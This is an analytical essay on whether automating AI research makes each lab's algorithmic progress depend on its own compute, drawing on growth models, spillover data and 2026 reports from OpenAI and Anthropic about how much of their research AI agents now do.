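# Automated AI research and whether each lab's own compute comes to drive its algorithmic progress

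## Where better algorithms come from, and who gets to use them

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI models, from writing code to planning and running experiments. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. AI companies, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind competed but also learned from one another, because their researchers published papers, talked and changed employers. A lab that gives the work to AI systems spends mainly on compute, the processing capacity of its chips, and less on salaries. If most research comes to run that way, each lab may develop better algorithms for itself in proportion to the chips it controls, and the lab with the most chips may get further ahead of the rest. Whether either happens depends on how algorithms improve and how much of one lab's improvement reaches the others.

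### What a better algorithm saves

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute that a fixed capability requires. If a capability requires 90 units of compute today and A triples each year, the same capability will require 30 units next year and 10 the year after. By then, a lab can either use 10 units to reach that capability or use 90 units to train a model that would have required 810 with the old methods. Researchers call the 810 units the model's effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

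The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. It covered only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

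Later estimates try to cover the whole development process, including the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated a gain of about 3.5 times a year. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Over two years, the 90 units would shrink to about 7 at the 3.5-fold rate and to less than 1 at the tenfold rate. All of these numbers are uncertain. Labs publish so little about the later phases of training that, as Ho concedes, even the broader estimates may mostly reflect pre-training.

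### What a lab does with its compute

A lab divides its chips among four uses. Final training runs produce the models it releases. Experiment compute goes to trial runs and tests that show which changes in method are worth keeping. These experiments can take a lot of compute, because many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Serving customers takes compute whenever someone sends a model a request. Research inference compute runs the lab's AI researchers, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks alone or under human direction ("inference" means running a model after it has been trained).

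Compute that a lab devotes to one of these uses is not available for the others, a constraint that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds into a model of AI development. Experiments and AI researchers raise A, a final training run turns A into a product, and serving customers brings in money for more chips. Final training runs are the best-known use, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that they made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024.

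### One trend for everybody

The simplest way to model several labs at once is to give them all the same algorithms. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a frontier developer, which multiplies its investment in training compute by a factor g_i every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from the same yearly factor for better hardware, g_h, and the same yearly factor for better algorithms and data, g_a. Starting from the same effective compute C₀, after t years they have

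frontier developer: (g_i · g_a · g_h)^t · C₀

fixed-budget developer: (g_a · g_h)^t · C₀

Dividing the upper line by the lower cancels g_a and leaves g_i^t, the difference in investment. The speed of algorithmic progress therefore doesn't affect the ratio between the two developers. If their budgets grow at the same pace, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold, a point that Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes about any trick that helps both sides equally. Progress of this kind is exogenous, meaning that it is a trend common to the field and reaches a lab regardless of what the lab spends on research.

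In their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency rises with the calendar date alone, which implies that all labs are equally efficient at any given time. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls this implication "clearly false" and says the error could matter a great deal. Parker Whitfill has argued that if labs differ in quality, true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the published figure, or substantially faster.

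Even a freely available idea can help some labs more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 arithmetic operations to 26-fold at 30 times that size. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gain they measured at 2023 levels of compute. A lab with more training compute therefore gained more from the same published paper. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, and the figures for frontier-sized models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

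### Each lab's own effort

The alternative is to let each lab's A grow with its own research effort, R, the combined input of people, AI researchers and experiment compute. This is endogenous progress. Economists usually describe it with an equation that goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves. On the right, λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort at a given moment increases that speed. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, for instance because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent 1−β (beta) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. At β = 0, ideas get no harder to find, and constant effort produces a constant percentage gain every year. When β is above 0, ideas get harder to find, and the same effort produces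 a shrinking percentage gain.

Setting λ = 1 and β = 1 shows how quickly this slows progress. The equation then reduces to dA/dt = R, so a lab that holds its effort constant adds the same absolute amount to A each year. If A starts at 1 and reaches 3 after a year, it reaches 5 after two years and 7 after three. A capability that needed 90 units of compute at the start needs 30, then 18, then about 13. The first year looks the same as steady threefold annual progress, but by the third year the gain is only 1.4-fold, even though effort is unchanged. To keep tripling A, the lab would have to triple its effort every year.

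The general rule takes one more step. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which equals R^λ / A^β. That rate holds steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow at the same pace, and this happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one per cent more research effort. Tripling A takes three times the effort if the return is 1, and nine times if it is one half. Jones chose this form because earlier growth models implied that a bigger research sector would make growth permanently faster, which he argued did not fit the record of the industrialised economies. In his model, growth still comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on how fast inputs such as the population grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite later evidence of the same pattern in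 industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research. Estimates of the return for AI software are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

If two labs have the same λ and β, and their research efforts grow at the same rate but one's is ten times the other's, the equation implies that the larger lab pulls ahead at first. But its ideas also get harder to find sooner, so in the long run both labs' efficiency grows at the same rate, with the larger lab's A higher by a factor of 10^(λ/β). At a return of 1, that factor is ten. If the larger lab also has ten times the training compute, its lead in effective compute is a hundredfold under endogenous progress, compared with tenfold in the common-trend model.

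Automation affects algorithmic progress through R, the lab's research effort. When that effort came mostly from people, a lab could raise it only as fast as it could hire and train them. Cunningham and colleagues treat growth in R as an average of the growth in people, experiment compute and research inference compute, weighted by what the lab spends on each. The more of its budget a lab spends on running AI researchers, the more closely R follows its supply of chips.

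### Spillover and the actual mixture

An algorithm, unlike a chip, can serve any number of labs at once. Spillover is knowledge from one developer that improves another's algorithms without full payment. The standard example is the Transformer, which Google researchers published and the whole field now builds on. Ideas also spread through staff who change jobs, through rumour, and through the outputs of released models. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to start rivals working on it. Spillover runs in both directions, since large labs also read the work of small ones. It also weakens the incentive to do research, because the lab that pays for a discovery gets only part of the benefit. To account for this, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes an "R&D wedge" that lowers the effective return on research spending.

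With spillover, a lab's progress comes partly from its own research and partly from outside. Gan models this for two rival countries, but the same form fits two labs. The follower's capability grows through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of its gap to the leader each month, about 11 per cent in his calibration. The follower therefore gains less from the leader as it catches up. In the calibration, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to draw level with a leader that has stopped, and 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. That share is derived from the six- and twelve-month figures, which Gan took from a published scenario, and nobody has measured it.

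*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It splits the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: training compute, progress common to all developers, a fixed advantage for each developer, and a remainder specific to each model. Common progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 over the period. Developers' own advantages varied widely, with DeepSeek getting 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. At the top of the rankings, however, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

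Both kinds of progress appear in the data, but they are hard to separate. The common part is the average improvement from one period to the next, which labs could have produced by copying one another or by making the same discoveries separately. A developer's "own" advantage includes gains from training on the outputs of another developer's stronger model, which are also a form of spillover. The sample ends in early 2025, when people still did most of the research, so it is a baseline for human-run research. Automation could shift the balance between the two kinds of progress by letting a lab do more research of its own or by leaving fewer ways for ideas to reach other labs.

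### Dependence, acceleration and widening

Discussions of automated research often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that a lab's algorithmic progress depends on its own compute, that progress accelerates, and that the leader's advantage widens.

Algorithmic progress can depend on compute without accelerating. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of A, and they say the assumption rules out a runaway acceleration driven by software alone. Dependence on compute also need not widen the gap between labs, since the two labs in the example above end up a fixed distance apart.

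Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration, in the strong sense, as AI systems speeding up AI progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. It depends on feedback from better AI to faster research, but does not determine which labs benefit. If ideas spread quickly and completely, every lab speeds up together. The gap between labs can also widen without acceleration. Fogelson and colleagues describe a frontier developer that draws further ahead of another developer every year, even though both advance at constant rates, because only the frontier developer's budget grows.

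Whether a lead has widened also depends on how it is measured. If a follower stays exactly six months behind while the whole field speeds up, those six months contain more and more progress, so the gap in capability grows. But Fogelson and colleagues prove that on a test with a maximum score, two developers' scores must eventually converge, even if the ratio of their compute rises without limit.

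A self-reinforcing lead requires more than any of the three claims does. Being ahead has to speed up the leader's research by enough to outweigh both the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and whatever rivals learn from the leader.

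## How much AI research already runs on labs' own compute

A lab's chips can supply its research effort only to the extent that AI systems do the research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures about their own research teams, and both described work that had changed within months. Most of the figures measure activity, such as the hours that agents run or the lines of code they write. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The figures are much less useful for estimating how much of a lab's research effort now comes from its chips.

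### Agent-hours and dollars at OpenAI

The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. At the start of the year, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member used more than $600 of inference a day, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI ranked its staff by agent use and priced that use at API rates, which outside customers pay to run its models from their own software.

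API rates don't measure what the agents cost OpenAI to run. They may be closer to the revenue it gives up, because a chip that runs an agent for a researcher can't serve a customer, and OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that demand for models is growing faster than capacity. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. The average must be well above the $600 median. If the top tenth of staff use at least $7,000 a day each and the next four tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day even if everyone else uses nothing.

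OpenAI also adds up how long its agents run. In mid-August the total came to 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the August figure includes agents running side by side, as well as "subagents" that other agents start. A researcher who runs four agents from nine to five therefore adds four agent-workdays, whatever the agents produce. A faster model that did the same job in half the time would lower the figure.

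OpenAI also defines the human side of the ratio broadly, counting everyone in its research organisation as "researchers", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its data cover most agent use, but not all.

In July, OpenAI had reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had risen 100-fold in six months, and that internal use of agentic tokens had risen about 22-fold. (A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes.) Without starting values, we can't tell how large either became. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. The two increases are also hard to reconcile. If they cover the same work over the same months, and total research compute didn't shrink, then the average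 token took at least four and a half times as much compute at the end as at the start. That could happen if staff moved to larger models. Otherwise, the two figures measure different kinds of use.

### What the agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI that splits AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the tokens went on code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Token counts probably understate planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

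Part of the change is that OpenAI researchers seem to ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest in records going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew a great deal over that period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

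OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The rates also exclude sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so they cover the work that is easiest to check.

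By its own measurements, OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had judged in its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models that none of them reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that threshold as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant (quoted in Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*).

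One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did carry out a whole research project on itself. A language model normally needs a full pass through its network for each token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, which saves computation when the guesses are right. According to OpenAI, Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model. It then started training the model and intervened when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The new draft model raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 per cent.

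This project needed compute both to run Sol and to train the trial models. The result was models that take less compute to run but not less to train, so it wasn't algorithmic progress in the strict sense. But OpenAI can now run more AI researchers on the same chips without hiring anybody.

### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's most widely quoted figure comes from its *When AI builds itself*, which states that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent. In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic put the share for September at over 90 per cent. At Google, AI systems generated half of new code by early 2026, according to an Alphabet earnings call that Chan and colleagues cite.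 The companies may count AI-written code differently, so Google's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that it had automated less.

Code is also only part of research, and the amount of code written can grow faster than research progresses. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

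In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would have without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easier. Even so, Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

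Outsiders were more doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says a real fourfold gain would justify radically earlier forecasts of advanced AI, and that better measurement is hard but doable. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had already criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Even an accurate answer would describe one person's output, not the pace of the whole lab. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

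A newer estimate tries to measure who directs the work. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the share Claude led, under human supervision, had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so a system from the same family helped to do the work and then judged who had led it. A steady bias in the ratings would distort the level more than the trend, and the rise is too large to dismiss as noise. But a lab could hand over a quarter of its work to AI while spending much more or much less than a quarter of its research budget on the chips that do it.

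Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses what to do next, the part of research that people have mostly kept. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed Claude models only the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. Because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher could have done better, the test shows that Claude is improving, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

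In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 agent-hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of commercial size.

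That experiment is unusual in having a price, which works out at about $22 of compute per agent-hour. OpenAI's figures imply at least $38 at list prices, if its daily spending and its agent-hours refer to the same working days. An agent-hour in these examples costs tens of dollars, so a lab can buy a great many of them if it has the chips. Anthropic says of its own work that carrying out an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes compute, and that the speed of large-scale research depends mostly on how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly it gets the results.

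### Where the chips go

Research at the leading labs depended on compute well before AI agents did much of the research. Denain and Wu estimate that experiments already used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. AI agents now help run experiments, but they also use chips that could otherwise run more of them.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a lab can reallocate its chips. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that a model called Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. OpenAI analysed the effect on some of its reinforcement learning workloads, in which models learn from scored attempts at tasks. Over the next week, the allocation of processors to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by 59.2 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset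 about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in these workloads.

OpenAI had put most of the freed capacity to other uses within a week, faster than a lab can retrain its staff. However, the data cover only one kind of training and don't show whether OpenAI moves chips as easily between experiments and running AI researchers.

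No lab publishes the share of its research spending that goes to inference. That share matters because Cunningham and colleagues weight each input to research effort by what the lab spends on it. Two invented budgets show how much depends on the weights:

| Share of research spending | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 10% |
| Experiment compute | 60% | 40% |
| Research inference compute | 10% | 50% |
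| Rise in research effort if both kinds of compute double and staff stay the same | 1.6-fold | 1.9-fold |

The last row is 2 raised to the power of compute's combined share, which gives 2^0.7 in the first case and 2^0.9 in the second. Even the lab that has automated little gets most of the benefit of extra chips, because experiments already take up much of its budget. On this rule, automation strengthens an existing dependence on compute. The rule assumes that the shares stay fixed as compute grows, and it does not settle whether AI labour can substitute for experiments.

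### What labs could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements of research automation and its effects. Two would supply the missing numbers most directly. The first is how many arithmetic operations a lab uses for each stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. A growing company will use more inference of every kind, so internal use has to be compared with external use. If internal use grows fivefold while external use doubles, the lab has probably handed more of its research to AI, whereas growth alone could explain a doubling of both.

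Labs already track their compute closely because they have to plan and pay for it. The main difficulty would be sorting jobs into categories. The measure can still be misleading, because an efficiency gain such as the one from Sol's draft model would reduce the compute AI researchers need, and their share of compute could fall even if they did as much work as before.

The second measurement is the capital share of research spending:

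capital share = 100 × (compute costs for research and development) / (total research and development spending)

In the invented budgets above, this share rises from 70 to 90 per cent. It would also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a larger final training run or more expensive chips. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading it alongside the distribution of compute, which separates spending on inference from spending on training.

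Their list also includes software that tracks how researchers spend their time, regular staff surveys, and records of what AI systems may do without human approval. Another item, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score, comes close to measuring algorithmic progress itself. If every lab reported this figure separately, outsiders could see whether efficiency was rising faster at the labs with more compute. The figure would not show why, since better data or larger-scale training can produce the same gain as automated research.

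A lab could score high on all these measures and still see little acceleration in its research. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab might automate nearly everything and still be held up by one activity that needs people, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that activity could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the scores.

Labs would collect most of the data themselves, and they have reasons to keep it private. Many stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team reviewed internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic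 in October 2026* (2026), including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

Chan and colleagues expect the same objection to their own proposals. They rate data on the distribution of compute as highly sensitive because it would reveal a lab's resources and research productivity to competitors. They suggest that labs instead report confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals would show how far research had shifted to compute, but would hide differences between labs.

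## The case that leads become self-reinforcing

When a lab's own AI systems do much of its research, being ahead can help it stay ahead. More chips and a better model let the lab do more research, the research produces better algorithms, and better algorithms let it get more out of the same chips. Several authors expect this loop to widen the gaps between developers, but their claims differ greatly in strength.

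### How the loop works

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a lab can use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model at the time could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

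The number of copies of its model that a lab can run rises with scale. Under the scaling rules Eth and Davidson use, a lab with 100 times the training compute trains a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much data. Each copy takes 10 times as much compute to run, but the lab has 100 times as much, so it can run 10 times as many copies. The same arithmetic applies to two labs at the same moment. If one has four times as many chips as the other, it can train a model twice as large and still run twice as many copies, so its AI researchers are both better and more numerous.

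One copy of a model may do less work than one human researcher. Eth and Davidson say the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. That would still be a large research staff, and its size would depend on the lab's chips.

The leader also gets to use its best models first. Labs often use new models in their own research before the public can use them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with staff of leading labs. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* came out in April 2025. Rivals can't use the leader's model in their own research until it is released, and by then the leader may be using a newer one.

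The AI researchers then look for better algorithms. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months under human researchers, and suggest a ballpark figure of every month or two once AI systems do all the work. Doubling every six months is a fourfold gain in a year, while doubling every two months is a 64-fold gain. Both figures exclude any growth in the number of chips.

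Better algorithms, in turn, let a lab do more research. Many improvements that reduce the compute needed to train a model also reduce the compute needed to run it. If the compute needed to run a model of a given capability halves every six months, the same chips can run four times as many equally capable AI researchers after a year. The lab could instead use a gain in training efficiency to build a more capable model. As Eth and Davidson point out, it can't use the full gain for both purposes, but either choice gives it more research effort than before.

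The last part of the argument is that rivals get little of this. Forethought expects labs to keep their most dangerous capabilities private for safety reasons and to share others only after a delay. Labs also have commercial reasons for secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. If labs employed fewer human researchers, fewer people could take methods to a new employer. Copying even a known method takes time. Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that a follower would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving.

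In a slower feedback loop, better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual AI companies. This loop changes the ratio of two labs' compute, whereas the loop through algorithms could widen a gap between them even if that ratio stayed the same.

### How far each author goes

Ho is the most cautious. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, he compares frontier labs with labs that have about a tenth of their compute, and calls automated research a "wildcard". A frontier lab can run more of the best AI systems on its own research, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 he thought the gains were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. He wrote this before OpenAI and Anthropic published their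 figures for the summer, which showed a steep rise in how much work their agents did.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that speed up AI research. One of them, Agent-1, is good at this partly because OpenBrain can train it on its own large codebase. With such assistants, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would without them, and faster than its competitors do. In a year, it would make progress that would have taken 18 months without them. If a rival's assistants sped up its work by 25 per cent, the rival would make 15 months of progress in the same year, and OpenBrain's lead would grow by three months.

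Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, goes much further. It argues that the first project to fully automate AI research might soon have capabilities far beyond its competitors'. This argument relies on an estimate by Tom Davidson, one of the report's authors, of a 40 per cent chance that software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. In that case, a four-month lead would be as large as the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The leader could extend that lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotaging them. Forethought also gives reasons why the number of leading developers might grow, including the low cost of catching up and theft of models, but considers them weaker.

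The 40 per cent figure is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed. It is also conditional on full automation, a much stronger condition than the assistance described early in *AI 2027* or the partial automation that labs report.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that if the acceleration of AI progress became self-sustaining, fairly small differences in technical skill between providers could lead to large gaps in capability and power. Their own rough calibration suggests that feedback is not yet strong enough for this to happen. Toner and colleagues say that if research speeds up, a lab's internal models may move further ahead of public ones, which would increase the lab's power relative to everyone else. Participants in their workshop broadly agreed that extreme acceleration was possible, but disagreed about whether progress was more likely to speed up or level off.

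### A lab that makes 30 per cent of its own progress

Automation can change where a lab's progress comes from, as some simple arithmetic shows. The numbers here and in the next two parts are illustrations, not forecasts. Suppose a lab produces 30 per cent of its algorithmic progress itself and gets 70 per cent from other labs, universities and open-source projects. It then automates its research, which speeds up its own part 15-fold, while the outside part continues at the old pace.

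before: 0.3 + 0.7 = 1

after: (0.3 × 15) + 0.7 = 5.2

Total progress rises 5.2-fold, and the share that comes from the lab's own work goes from 30 per cent to 4.5/5.2, or about 87 per cent. The total rises by much less than 15-fold because most of the lab's progress used to come from people outside it, whose work has not changed.

The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If automation only doubles the progress the lab makes itself, total progress rises 1.3-fold and the lab's own share reaches just 46 per cent, so most of its progress still comes from outside. These figures hold only if the two sources produce different ideas. If the lab's AI researchers mainly find things that would soon have arrived from elsewhere, total progress is smaller.

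If all the other contributors also speed up 15-fold and share their work as freely as before, every lab progresses 15 times as fast and the home-made share stays at 30 per cent. If they share only a tenth as large a fraction of their work as before, the outside part is 0.7 × 15 × 0.1 = 1.05, and the home-made share rises to 81 per cent. Automation therefore makes a lab depend more on its own research when the lab automates ahead of the others or when the others share much less of their work.

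### What a compute lead becomes without spillover

The extreme case is a world in which nothing spreads. Take two labs that follow the Jones equation from the first section, with the same λ and β and a return to research r = λ/β. To include the feedback from better algorithms, let each lab's research effort be

R = X · A^s

where X is the lab's compute and A its algorithmic efficiency. The exponent s is the pass-through from better algorithms to research effort: if A rises by one per cent, the same chips produce s per cent more research. At s = 0, better algorithms do nothing for the research process. The formula leaves out human researchers, so it describes a lab that has automated nearly everything.

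In steady growth, as before, the ratio of the two labs' efficiency, a, equals the ratio of their research effort raised to the power r. If the leader has q times the follower's compute, its research effort is q · a^s times as large. So

a = (q · a^s)^r

Collecting the powers of a on one side gives a^(1−rs) = q^r, and therefore

a = q^(r/(1−rs))

For a leader with twice the compute (q = 2) and a return to research of 1, the results are:

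| Pass-through s | Leader's algorithmic efficiency, relative to follower | Leader's effective compute, relative to follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.585 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

The last column multiplies the efficiency lead by the twofold chip lead, on the assumption that each lab spends the same share of its chips on training. The value 0.585 follows from the rough calibration in Cunningham and colleagues and is very uncertain.

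At s = 0.585, the lead builds up in rounds. Twice the compute gives the leader algorithms twice as good. These raise its research effort by a further factor of 2^0.585, or 1.5, which improves its algorithms by another factor of 1.5. The next round multiplies them by 1.27 and the one after that by 1.15. The factors keep shrinking, and their product approaches 5.3. This supports Ho's claim. As automation raises s, a constant two-to-one gap in compute produces a wider gap in algorithms.

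A ratio of two is realistic for today's leading labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives median estimates for December 2025 of the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. OpenAI therefore had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute and 2.8 times SpaceXAI's. With r = 1 and s = 0.585, these ratios would eventually give OpenAI efficiency leads of about 2.5 times and 12 times. However, the estimates have wide error margins and include chips used to serve customers.

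The formula breaks down when rs reaches 1, because the denominator of its exponent becomes zero. To see what happens there, put R = X · A^s into the growth rate of A, which is R^λ / A^β, and set λ = β = 1 for simplicity:

growth rate of A = X · A^(s−1)

If two labs have the same compute but one starts with algorithms that are 10 per cent better, whether its lead grows depends on s. At s = 0.585 the exponent is negative, so the leader's growth rate is about 4 per cent lower than the follower's and the lead shrinks. At s = 1.2 the exponent is positive, so the leader's growth rate is about 2 per cent higher, which increases its lead and raises its growth rate further. Above the threshold, even a tiny head start grows without limit. At the threshold, a head start in algorithms alone stays the same size, but a lead in compute makes the gap widen forever.

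Above the threshold, A also becomes infinite in a finite time in the equation, even with a fixed number of chips. This can't happen in a real lab, so r or s would have to fall at some point. The threshold therefore marks where a lead becomes self-reinforcing, but can't be used to predict how large the lead would become.

### Seven months behind in both cases

Below the threshold, the same model has a consequence that weakens the case. Suppose that both labs' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use for the world's stock of AI chips and that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives for growth since 2022. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present compute is then

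lag = ln(q) / ln(3.3)

For q = 2 this is 0.58 years, or about seven months. The follower has the chips that the leader had seven months ago. Since it turns chips into algorithms in the same way, in steady growth it also has the algorithms the leader had then. Neither r nor s appears in the formula, so the lag is the same with no feedback as at s = 0.585.

What changes is how much progress the seven months contain. Without feedback, efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year, and seven months are worth a factor of two. At s = 0.585 it grows about 18-fold a year, and seven months are worth a factor of 5.3. (That rate is above Ho's best guess of tenfold a year for recent progress. It is where growth would settle with nearly full automation, so it need not match the recent record.)

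Forethought's four-month lead becomes an enormous gap in capabilities because progress speeds up, but the follower can still reach the same point only four months later. Such a lead may matter a great deal if the leader can do something decisive in that time, such as sabotage a rival.

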